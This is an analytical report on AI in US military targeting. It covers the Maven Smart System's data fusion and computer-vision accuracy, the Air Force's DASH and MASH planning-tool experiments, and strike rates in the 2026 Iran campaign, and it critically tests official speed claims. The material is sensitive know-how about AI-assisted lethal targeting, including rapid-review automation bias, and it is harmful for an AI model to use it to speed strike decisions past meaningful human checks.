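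The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. Two years later the corps went to Germany in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and by May 2022 it was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". Each gave the approximate location of a possible target, often with its elevation and the time of observation. On some days the corps sent 70, and on one day 267. The Ukrainians did the firing, so these figures count targets that the Americans found and passed on. They don't measure how long each one took or how many strikes hit their intended targets.

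### From sensor report to strike

In 2024, the version of Maven used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, citing Manson's book. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget documents mention "thousands of discrete data streams". One source can carry many streams, so the two figures don't show how much the system has grown.

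Many sensors deliver data in their own formats. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the older method as "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst reads several screens and types the data into another system. Cukor, who founded the project, said in March 2026 that staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures are a rough impression, but they help explain why a shared format could matter as much as clever algorithms.

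Maven's software translates the feeds into common definitions, so a truck in a drone video and a truck in a soldier's report have the same fields for position, time and type, and both can appear on one map. Deciding whether they are the same truck is a further step, and it was the hard part of tracking the ship in the strait. CSIS describes an interface that makes it easy to move between sensor types, but says much less about how the software matches their reports. GAO lists persistent tracking of targets across domains among the functions the Pentagon wants from CJADC2 systems.

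Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. The targeting staff filters out targets that it may not lawfully attack, ranks the rest by priority and asks the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition*, by Probasco (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this process for the version that the 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop.

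Once a target is approved, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through a drone or satellite. Analysts also store their damage assessments in the system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take "about eight or nine systems". In the five-part cycle described earlier, Maven saves time on transmission, processing and passing the order to the unit that will carry it out. It doesn't shorten the wait for a satellite to pass overhead, and people still make the decision.

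CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, because analysts can check the labels quickly. That depends on how carefully they check. An officer quoted in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The algorithm may have been right every time, or the officer may have stopped checking, as automation bias would predict. Probasco, however, found evidence that soldiers do check. They switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy, and developers improved one algorithm after soldiers told them it performed poorly when the weather changed.

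### What the language models do

Language models let users question the system in ordinary language. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at NGA before he left government in 2025, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. The models can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time.

Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe several tools. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. Another feature uses a language model to search the disclosure rules and help staff work out which intelligence they may release to allies. This may be one of the more useful additions, since releasing intelligence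 is notoriously slow.

These are the tools' intended uses, and CSIS cites no test of how well the tools perform them. The best-known demonstration, a 2023 Palantir video in which an assistant proposes courses of action, showed planned features in an invented scenario. Errors in detections can also produce false patterns. If a vision model misclassifies a certain kind of fuel truck as a missile launcher, a language model that processes its output could report weekly fuel deliveries to airfields as visits by missile launchers.

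These functions have run on Anthropic's model Claude. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using the model. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Palantir's chief executive has said that Palantir's products will probably work with other companies' models in future.

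### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps started in 2020. The exercises begin with simulations and build up to live fire at practice targets. They also test the software, which developers revise in 90-day cycles.

Probasco writes that the corps has used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the Iraq war that began in 2003, a cell many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps needed roughly 20 people in its cell, while the older cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

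The study doesn't define performance, which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of targets that the staff identified correctly. Probasco gives no data or reference for the comparison. She studied how the Army and its contractors developed Maven, and she considered the details of a system still in use unsuitable for publication. Her team interviewed people who had built or used the software and watched one exercise in June 2023. The corps, a research partner under a formal agreement, shared data from the system. The claim may therefore rest on good evidence, but outsiders can't check it, and it probably came from people with a stake in the project.

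It's also unclear whether the two headcounts cover the same work. The 2,000 people that the wartime cell "benefitted from" may include analysts elsewhere who supplied it with information. The 20 presumably exclude the engineers from Palantir and other companies who worked beside the soldiers during exercises, and the people at NGA who produced computer-vision models. The wartime cell also had to find people who were trying to hide themselves and their vehicles, often among civilians, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. Practice targets are much easier to find, and mistakes with them are less serious.

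Still, the gap is so wide that a good part of it could remain after these corrections. If only one in ten of the 2,000 did work comparable to that of the 20, Maven would have cut the staff by 90 percent. That matters to an army short of analysts, but it doesn't show that a commander gets an answer sooner, because the corps is said only to have matched the older cell.

Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each of them choosing or dismissing a target. A cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, including any second opinion. The record day in 2022 averaged about 11 targets an hour. Officials from the corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and that they thought advanced AI could raise this to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. At such rates the staff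 could examine only a few cases closely and would have to trust the software with the rest, unless the Army added reviewers instead of using the technology to reduce their number.

### Tenfold and fivefold

Manson's book is also the source of the claim that computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and that language models add a fivefold increase. CSIS repeats the claim and attributes it to an unnamed NGA official, but gives no starting or finishing time and doesn't list the steps included. If the two gains multiply, targeting would be 50 times as fast, and the 90-minute sequence in the earlier example would take less than two minutes. But 20 of those 90 minutes were spent getting a sensor into position, which no language model can shorten, so the official must have meant some part of the staff's work.

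The GAO report describes a second tenfold gain, in the number of targets that Central Command said it could identify and act on in 24 hours. The command credited data-sharing and processing methods from the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which the Pentagon runs about every three months. CSIS also cites a tenfold gain for the war against Iran, in which US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

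These two figures measure volume, which can grow without any gain in speed. A staff that works on ten targets at once instead of one at a time will finish ten times as many in a day, though each takes as long as before. Higher volume helps against an enemy with many fixed sites, but hitting a missile launcher that moves every half hour depends on the time per target.

Stanley said at a conference, reported in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now see them within minutes, with detections already marked. He gave no measurements either, but he named the stage that had become faster, and his claim is believable because Project Maven set out to automate the marking of objects in images. The claim supports the argument that fusion speeds up understanding, but whether the whole cycle becomes shorter depends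 on what commanders do with the images.

### How often the software is right

Published accuracy figures for Maven's detections are few and mostly old. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, covers the first deployment to the Middle East, where the algorithm processed video from ScanEagle drones. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, compares results in two countries. Manson reported the most detailed figures in a 2024 Bloomberg article, including a comparison with the corps' analysts.

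| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, first years | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 80 percent accurate after a week | Trajectory Magazine |
| Afghanistan | 70 percent success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, same models | 30 percent success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024 | About 60 percent correct, against 84 percent for analysts | Manson |
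| The same, in bad conditions | Under 30 percent correct | Manson |

None of these sources specifies whether "accurate" refers to the share of real objects that the software found or the share of its detections that were right. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the early results from Somalia and the Middle East may be less contradictory than they look.

How well the algorithms recognise objects depends heavily on the setting. People appeared against dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan and green jungle in the Philippines. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training one algorithm can take 10,000 correctly labelled images, so a force that moves to a new theatre may begin the war with its least reliable models, when commanders most want fast answers.

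Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful because it can examine more photographs. Suppose a region contains 1,000 tanks, each in a different photograph, and analysts have time to examine one photograph in 20. If they spot 84 percent of the tanks in those photographs, they find 42. Software that examines every photograph and spots 60 percent finds 600. But if four out of five of the boxes it draws around suspected tanks are wrong, analysts must check 3,000 boxes to identify those 600. If they don't have time, the force must either ignore most of the boxes or accept them unchecked.

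The officials who promoted Maven in September 2026 gave numbers of users and targets but no error rate. The 2024 figures seem to be the latest public comparison with human analysts, and models have probably improved since then. Shelby Pierson, NGA's former director for analysis, writes of models that outperform people working alone but gives no figures. In *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson 2026), she calls the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. By her account, analysts were still scanning most imagery by hand as of January 2026.

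Pierson wants the military to adopt computer vision faster, which makes the difficulties she concedes more credible. General analysis often requires only identifying an object as a tank, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. The labelled images needed for this are hard to obtain and go out of date when an enemy modifies or disguises its vehicles. Secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the images they need for retraining. She also finds little doctrine on how to handle a model's confidence scores, or on how its errors carry through into finished intelligence. An analyst may see that a detection is 70 percent certain but have no rule for what to do with it.

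Detection accuracy is only one kind of reliability, because a model can outline a building perfectly without identifying who is inside. This limit is relevant to the strike on a school in Minab that Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

### Adoption by late 2026

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. He linked the increase to the war against Iran. The armed services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function, use Maven. NATO acquired its own version from Palantir in the spring of 2025.

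The growth continued through the autumn. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the units covered. The Coast Guard included Maven in a plan published in November, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of the new users will never choose a target, because the Pentagon is adding data on supplies, unit readiness and budgets. A force that finds targets faster also runs out of missiles faster, and Stanley said the Iran war had revealed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

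The Pentagon planned to spend about $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the budget line that pays for Maven and related command software. For fiscal 2027 it requested more than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, and it plans to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. In 2025 it raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

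On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget. His memo set almost two dozen tasks for the transition, due by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop. It moved oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Feinberg also wrote that the new status would make rigorous testing standards and clear accountability possible, Bloomberg (2026) reported. By then tens of thousands of people were already using the system, some of them in a war. Maven had been tested before, by a company the project hired to evaluate its software continuously during the Scarlet Dragon years.

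A shortage of computing power may slow the models' improvement. Mazol said the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres and wants Congress to fund secure ones. Until it has them, training on the newest and most relevant images may be slower.

### CJADC2 without a measure of progress

Maven is one part of CJADC2, the plan to link the sensors and forces of all services and allies. GAO examined the plan between December 2022 and April 2025 and spoke to all 11 combatant commands. It found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide investment in CJADC2 and no way to track progress towards its goals. GAO warned that without clear direction the services would achieve CJADC2 "much more slowly and inefficiently, if at all".

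The Pentagon had moved away from its original promise to connect every sensor to every shooter, which a senior Air Force official told GAO was now widely seen as unrealistic. In October 2024 it agreed on 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, from tracking targets to sharing data with allies. GAO welcomed this, but several commands still couldn't explain how their projects contributed. Many had bought or built separate systems, and units that ran successful experiments had no regular way to pass on what they had learned.

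Some obstacles are legal and diplomatic. A report marked as closed to foreigners stays closed until someone with authority changes the marking. If Australia and Japan have not agreed to share data with each other, the United States can't put both in the same network, even though it has agreements with each. Maven can limit what each user sees according to clearance and role, which helps with restricted reports but does little about missing agreements between countries.

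GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework with measures of progress, set up a way to share lessons and make a plan for the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two recommendations and partly accepted the first, saying its existing process for managing groups of programmes would meet the need once that process matured. GAO's web page for the report lists all three as open. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) covers a narrower part of the plan, information sharing with partner countries. Officials had acted on one of its recommendations by the time it came out in July 2025 and had agreed to carry out the others.

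Since then, the Pentagon has responded mainly by consolidating. In January 2026, DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite* described a proposal to bring Maven and related CJADC2 work under one office, and Feinberg's memo asked officials to study this. Putting every command on Maven would reduce the number of separate systems, which was a large part of GAO's complaint, but it would also make the military more dependent on Palantir. Officials had told GAO that they feared being locked in to a single supplier of AI software, though the report named no company. The Defense Department owns the data and interfaces in Maven, according to a Marine Corps message that Vincent quotes, which should make it easier to change suppliers.

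Even after consolidation, the figures that officials give in public (users, data streams and targets struck) don't show whether decisions have become faster or better. To test the argument for speed, the Pentagon would need to record how long each stage takes for a typical target, how many detections are wrong and how often a human check stops a mistaken strike. Maven's own logs could probably supply much of this, since the same software handles a target from detection to damage assessment.

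It has become harder to tell who is accountable for Maven. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its new website names only its two most senior officials. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons declined in late November to confirm who was directing the Maven programme. An anonymous source told her that the director appointed in August had already left.

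## The US Air Force's experiments with AI planning tools, 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the US Air Force held at least five two-week experiments with AI planning tools in Las Vegas. Battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, worked on simulated battles first without and then with new AI software. This was close to timing the same staff on similar problems with and without the software. The figures that officials give for Maven don't come from such a comparison. Four of the experiments were called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). A larger one, MASH, combined several tools.

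The planning tools start roughly where fusion ends. In the experiments, a simulation supplied the objects on the map, and the software proposed what to do about them. The experiments therefore show what happens to the decision stage when software speeds up part of it, but not how accurate fusion is.

The Air Force chose the tasks from its Transformational Model, a list of 52 decisions that together make up command and control. Colonel Jonathan Zall developed it in 2022. Thirteen of the decisions belong to battle management, and each feeds into the next, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The 2025 experiments covered three of them:

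1. "Perceive actionable entity": what could and should friendly forces do about this object?
2. "Match effectors": which weapon or other system suits the job best?
3. "Generate battle courses of action": what else does the plan need, such as refuelling or jamming, and when?

Each event began with a baseline, in which battle managers worked through a scenario using the tools they have at their home bases. Companies watched, wrote software and tried it in further simulations while the battle managers pointed out its faults. The events took place in unclassified offices so that more companies could take part. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, of the squadron that hosts the series, distinguished it from testing, in which "people go in expecting to pass".

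### DASH-1: what to do about an object

In April 2025 four companies and a team of military programmers wrote software for the first of these decisions. It had to propose actions, from strikes to rescues, that were possible, permissible and desirable. US and Canadian battle managers did one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), a release from the public affairs office of the wing involved, reported that people using the software took on average a seventh as long to decide. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

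Timing people and software together was a good choice, because a commander has to wait for both. But the Air Force released only the ratio, and cutting 14 minutes to two would matter far more in most operations than cutting 14 seconds to two. The battle managers also used the software second, after practising on a similar scenario, which may account for part of the gain.

### DASH-2: which weapon to use

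The July 2025 experiment dealt with matching weapons to already identified targets. Six companies and a military team took part. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained that the task is slow by hand because a strike may need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link, and somebody has to find them all. The simulation added Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. The software read each incoming task and ranked the available options, often with reasons.

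In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, said the software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to generate three. This is the best-known result, but other official figures are hard to reconcile with it.

| Who gave the figure | Speed | Number of options |
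|---|---|---|
| General Claude | 8 seconds against 16 minutes, or 120 times as fast | 10 against 3 |
| Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team | 16 times as fast | 30 times as many |
| Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a participant | About 10 minutes without software, "much faster" with it | Not given |
| Ohlund, on the two most productive companies | Not given | More than 6,000 for about 20 problems in an hour |

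If people produced three options per problem, 30 times as many would be 90, but 6,000 options for 20 problems is 300 each. The counts may come from different tools or runs. A sixteen-fold gain on 16 minutes would mean one minute, which might be how long a team took with the software's help, but Ohlund didn't explain his figure. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold gain by dividing the software's options per second by the people's. A longer list of options raises that ratio, although a commander usually carries out only one plan per target.

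Some of the ten options wouldn't have worked. General Claude gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the heat that the weapon homes in on. The software had left out the weather, although The War Zone's headline refers to hallucinations, a term for answers that an AI model invents. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney told DefenseScoop that in some runs the Air Force hadn't supplied any weather data. A battle manager would have thought of the weather without a prompt. Errors like this are harder to spot than nonsense, as Breaking Defense pointed out, because the reviewer has to know how each weapon's guidance works.

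According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software was as accurate as people. It could still have made mistakes, since the people may have made them too. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time. At that rate, about 1,800 of 6,000 options would be invalid. A single correction "would have" raised the rate above 90 percent, but that figure is a projection.

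### DASH-3: a whole course of action

In September 2025 the software had to produce complete courses of action. Six companies and a military team competed, and the battle managers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. In others the crews had to gather intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal or protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

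This time the software outperformed people on quality as well as speed. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the tools needed less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. It also reports that 97 percent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of people's options. Henley quotes Ohlund's claim that the software was "up to 90% faster". Taken literally, 90 percent faster than 19 minutes is 10 minutes, but if Ohlund meant 90 percent less time, it is just under two minutes. Either figure is too slow for the software alone, which cut the time by about 95 percent, so the claim might describe the software and people together.

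Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations. That is encouraging, but the weapon in the cloud was an error of omission, and DASH-3 didn't fully test for that kind of error because its simulation couldn't handle weather properly. Staff introduced the effects of weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began the experiment as a sceptic but came to trust the tools. She called some of the results "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Such solutions need more work before anyone can fly them, and the comparison with 19 minutes should include the time for that work.

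### MASH: three tools in a row

In May 2026, MASH joined the three decisions into one sequence. The first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the systems that could carry them out, and the third added the supporting forces. In each simulation, the three tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force members worked in the crews for the first time.

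The main public result is one officer's estimate. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool it completed five or six in that time. That is roughly ten minutes each. His team had also gained a week's practice, so the tool may not account for all of the gain. The gain is close to the seven-fold one in DASH-1, which also covered people and software together, and far below the 120-fold gain for software alone in DASH-2. Ohlund described only "initial trends" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, because the analysis was still under way.

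Linking the tools shows that software from competing companies can exchange data, which is hard to achieve in CJADC2. But linking them also lets errors accumulate. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only 73 percent of cases, unless a person caught the mistakes between steps.

### How fair was 97 against 48?

Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the DASH-3 crews outside their normal training and gave them an hour for problems that crossed several domains. Most participants knew Air Force operations in the air, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. A headquarters planning to protect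 a drifting warship would normally ask a naval officer, so the 48 percent figure is a poor estimate of how well a full joint staff plans.

The estimate may be fair for a small crew that has lost contact with its specialists, which is common in war. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said after DASH-2 that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that this was a reason to want the software. For one task, he had first thought of using a reconnaissance plane, when a satellite might have done the job without risk to a crew.

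The data also put people at a disadvantage. Real performance figures for missiles and jammers are classified, and getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, so the Air Force used unclassified approximations. Battle managers had to learn these from about 20 pages of documents, and many forgot or misremembered them under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. Such recall is a strength of software, but on real networks the crews would have been using figures they already knew.

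The software started from the same documents, but developers at the company behind the 97 percent result first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their program could use. The time of under a minute excludes this work. In a war, somebody would have to repeat part of it whenever the enemy fielded a new jammer or a base ran out of a type of missile.

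The organisers also deliberately put the crews under stress. Ohlund makes a good case for this, since battle managers will be under stress in a war and software won't.

Reporting only the best of six tools can overstate how good that tool is, because its score may be partly luck. If all six produced valid options 85 percent of the time in the long run, and judges rated 30 options from each, the top tool would score about 93 percent on average by luck alone. The 85 and the 30 are invented, and Henley gives neither the number of options judged nor the other five tools' scores. The companies also weren't a random sample, since Ohlund's team had picked them from many proposals as the ones that best understood the problem, according to AFCEA. The 48 percent, by contrast, seems to describe people in general, not the best crew.

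These objections reduce the gap by an unknown amount. They probably don't remove it, because 97 against 48 is a large difference and the software was also much faster. But in DASH-1 and DASH-2 the software made about as many errors as people did, so one good result on one set of problems isn't enough to show that it plans better.

### The time to check ten options

General Claude expects that people will have to check the software's options "for the foreseeable future". The experiments' published results don't include how long a check takes, so the following calculation is an illustration. Let g be the time to generate the options, n the number of options and c the time a person needs to check each one:

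total time = g + n × c

In DASH-2, the software generated ten options in eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes. If each option took 90 seconds to check, generating and checking all ten would take 8 + 10 × 90 = 908 seconds, or 15 minutes 8 seconds. Software that generates options 120 times as fast would then shorten the cycle by 52 seconds.

The comparison slightly favors the human planners, because it assumes that they check their own options as they write them. If a second person also spent 90 seconds checking each of the three human options, the human total would rise to 20 minutes 30 seconds.

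A reviewer could also stop at the first valid option. If 70 percent of options are valid, that takes 1.4 checks on average, and the whole cycle lasts about 2 minutes 17 seconds. This would be a large gain in speed, but the commander would have one checked option instead of ten. Officials advertise both speed and wider choice, which are hard to achieve together with one reviewer. Checking all 300 options for a problem at 90 seconds each would take seven and a half hours, so people would have to rely on the software's ranking and leave most of the options unread.

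The easiest way to save time is to check less. If each check takes ten seconds, the cycle for ten options falls to 1 minute 48 seconds. Suppose three of the ten options are faulty, and that a long check catches 90 percent of faulty options while a short check catches 50 percent. About 4 percent of the options that remain after long checks would be faulty, compared with about 18 percent after short checks. Automation bias would raise both figures.

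### The slowest step sets the pace

The same problem arises in any process in which only some steps become faster. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, speeding up a step that takes a share p of the total time can't make the whole sequence more than 1/(1 − p) times as fast. If all 13 battle-management decisions took equally long, p would be 1/13 for the single decision in DASH-3, and even instant software would make the sequence only 1.08 times as fast. For the three decisions in MASH, the limit would be 1.3 times. The decisions surely differ in length, and writing a course of action may be one of the longest, so the real limits could be higher.

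This formula applies to one target at a time. When many targets arrive, different people can work on different steps at once, as on an assembly line, and the slowest remaining step sets the pace:

targets per hour = 60 / (minutes per target at the slowest step)

Software that takes eight seconds per target could produce 450 lists of options an hour. One reviewer who takes 15 minutes per list can check four of them in that hour, and the rest wait. Four reviewers can check 16. If the commander then needs five minutes for each decision, the limit is 12 decisions an hour, and neither a fifth reviewer nor faster software would raise it. To raise it, a headquarters has to add people at the slow step, make that step easier or skip it.

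Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the purchase of the Air Force's command software, wants to give AI narrow tasks so that its answers are easier to check. Staff then have a good intuition of what the answer should look like, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the most impressive result of the series. In DASH-3, the software helped most where crews lacked training, and someone who has never worked with naval weapons would struggle to notice that a plan misuses one.

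Software could do some of the checking. Corbett (2026), of the US Army's Cyber Institute at West Point, writes in *AGAMOTTO* that current command systems lack a built-in simulation that would let commanders test courses of action during an operation. The AGAMOTTO project aims to provide one. A simulation could reject plans in which an aircraft runs out of fuel or arrives too late, leaving people fewer to read. But if the simulation and the planning tool use the same data, and those data leave out the weather, both will accept the infrared weapon. The second approval would then add no more evidence than a second copy of the same sensor report.

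### A fairer trial

A fairer trial would measure the time from when a problem arrives to when a qualified commander approves a plan, including any time spent checking and repairing the plan. Half the crews would use the software first and half would work without it first, to separate the software's effect from that of practice. The crews would have the same specialists as in real operations, and either data they already know or enough time to learn it.

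A third group could work without the planning tool but with the cleaned-up data and a good search function. If it did nearly as well as the group with AI, the Air Force would know that much of the benefit came from the cleaned-up data, which is cheaper and easier to check than a planning model. Organisers would choose the best tool in one round and report its score from a second round with new problems. Judges would rate plans without knowing who or what had written them. They would also record how serious each error was, because hitting the wrong building is far worse than wasting fuel, even though either error makes a plan invalid.

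The organisers would also need to plant errors in the trial, such as a forty-minute-old track that looks fresh or a decoy with a warship's radar. They could then compare how often crews with and without the software catch these errors. An experiment that assumes every track is correct would count an otherwise sound plan as valid even if it targeted the wrong ship.

The July 2026 DASH moved partly in this direction. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew through problems with no perfect answer, in which the rules of engagement could change during the run. Software from the research laboratory measured both the baseline runs and the runs with the companies' tools in real time, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The Air Force should therefore have times for both, but the release gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

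## The US air campaign against Iran in 2026: did speed overwhelm the opponent?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and kept bombing for 38 days. The Pentagon used Maven throughout the campaign, which it called Operation Epic Fury. The campaign is the largest test so far of the claim that faster targeting lets one side act before the other can respond. It isn't a clean test, because the United States would have been far stronger than Iran without any AI.

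### The pace of the strikes

Nearly all the published figures come from US officials. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first-day count at a briefing on 2 March, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). The later counts come from Central Command (CENTCOM). Phillips (2026) reported the three-day count in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, and Mobility Engineering Technology reported the ten-day count in *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The rest appear in successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

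| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | Iran Watch |
| 72 hours | More than 1,700 | 350 | Phillips |
| 10 days | More than 5,000 | 470 | Mobility Engineering Technology |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

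The average number of targets per day fell by about two-thirds after the first day and never returned to its opening level. Smaller changes mean little because the counts are rough and some may have been out of date. For example, the White House gave a total of 9,000 targets on 25 March, according to Dawn's *‘Operation Epic Fury has been a resounding military triumph’, claims White House* (2026). Central Command gave a total of 11,000 three days later, which would imply almost 670 targets a day over those three days.

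Use of the software grew during the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in May that the number of users had quadrupled and that daily consumption of AI data had risen eightfold. If software had limited the pace, that growth should have raised the number of targets per day. The limit was probably something else, such as a shortage of aircraft, munitions or targets still worth hitting. If worthwhile targets were running out, the falling rate would be a sign of success.

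Some reports gave the total as "13,000 strikes", but the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) counted targets. A target can be a single radar, launcher or bunker, according to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, so one air base may contain dozens. One target can also take many weapons. Caine said on 2 March that US forces had delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance in two days, when the target count was between 1,000 and 1,700. Even 20,000 pieces would mean about a dozen per target. The White House also mixed the units, calling 2,000 command sites "targets" in one place and citing 2,000 "strikes" in another.

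### Prepared targets and new ones

An interval of 86 seconds between targets measures volume, not how long decisions took. Caine called the opening attack the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets. The Pentagon spent the 30 days before the attack moving ships, aircraft and fuel into the region. President Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on 27 February, and the main attack began more than nine and a half hours later. Some B-2 bombers flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States, so they took off most of a day before they dropped their bombs.

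With that much preparation, a very fast attack can follow slow decisions. If 20 analysts had worked eight hours a day for those 30 days on a list of 1,000 targets, they would have had 4,800 hours, or almost five per target. Long preparation leaves time for checks, but it also lets records go out of date, as the strike on a school in Minab showed on the first day.

Fusion could still have helped with a target list prepared in advance. Somebody had to confirm that mobile launchers had not moved, match weapons to targets and keep more than 100 aircraft out of one another's way. On this kind of work, Stanley told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley 2026) that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours.

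The best public evidence of targets found during the fighting comes from Caine, who said on 8 April that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic". The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) describes these as targets that appear once aircraft are already in the air. Caine said rapid command systems let US forces deal with them immediately, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. Dynamic targets made up 31 percent of the total, or about 105 a day. This is fewer than half of the 267 points of interest that the 18th Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine on its busiest day in 2022, although the corps only had to find those, not strike them.

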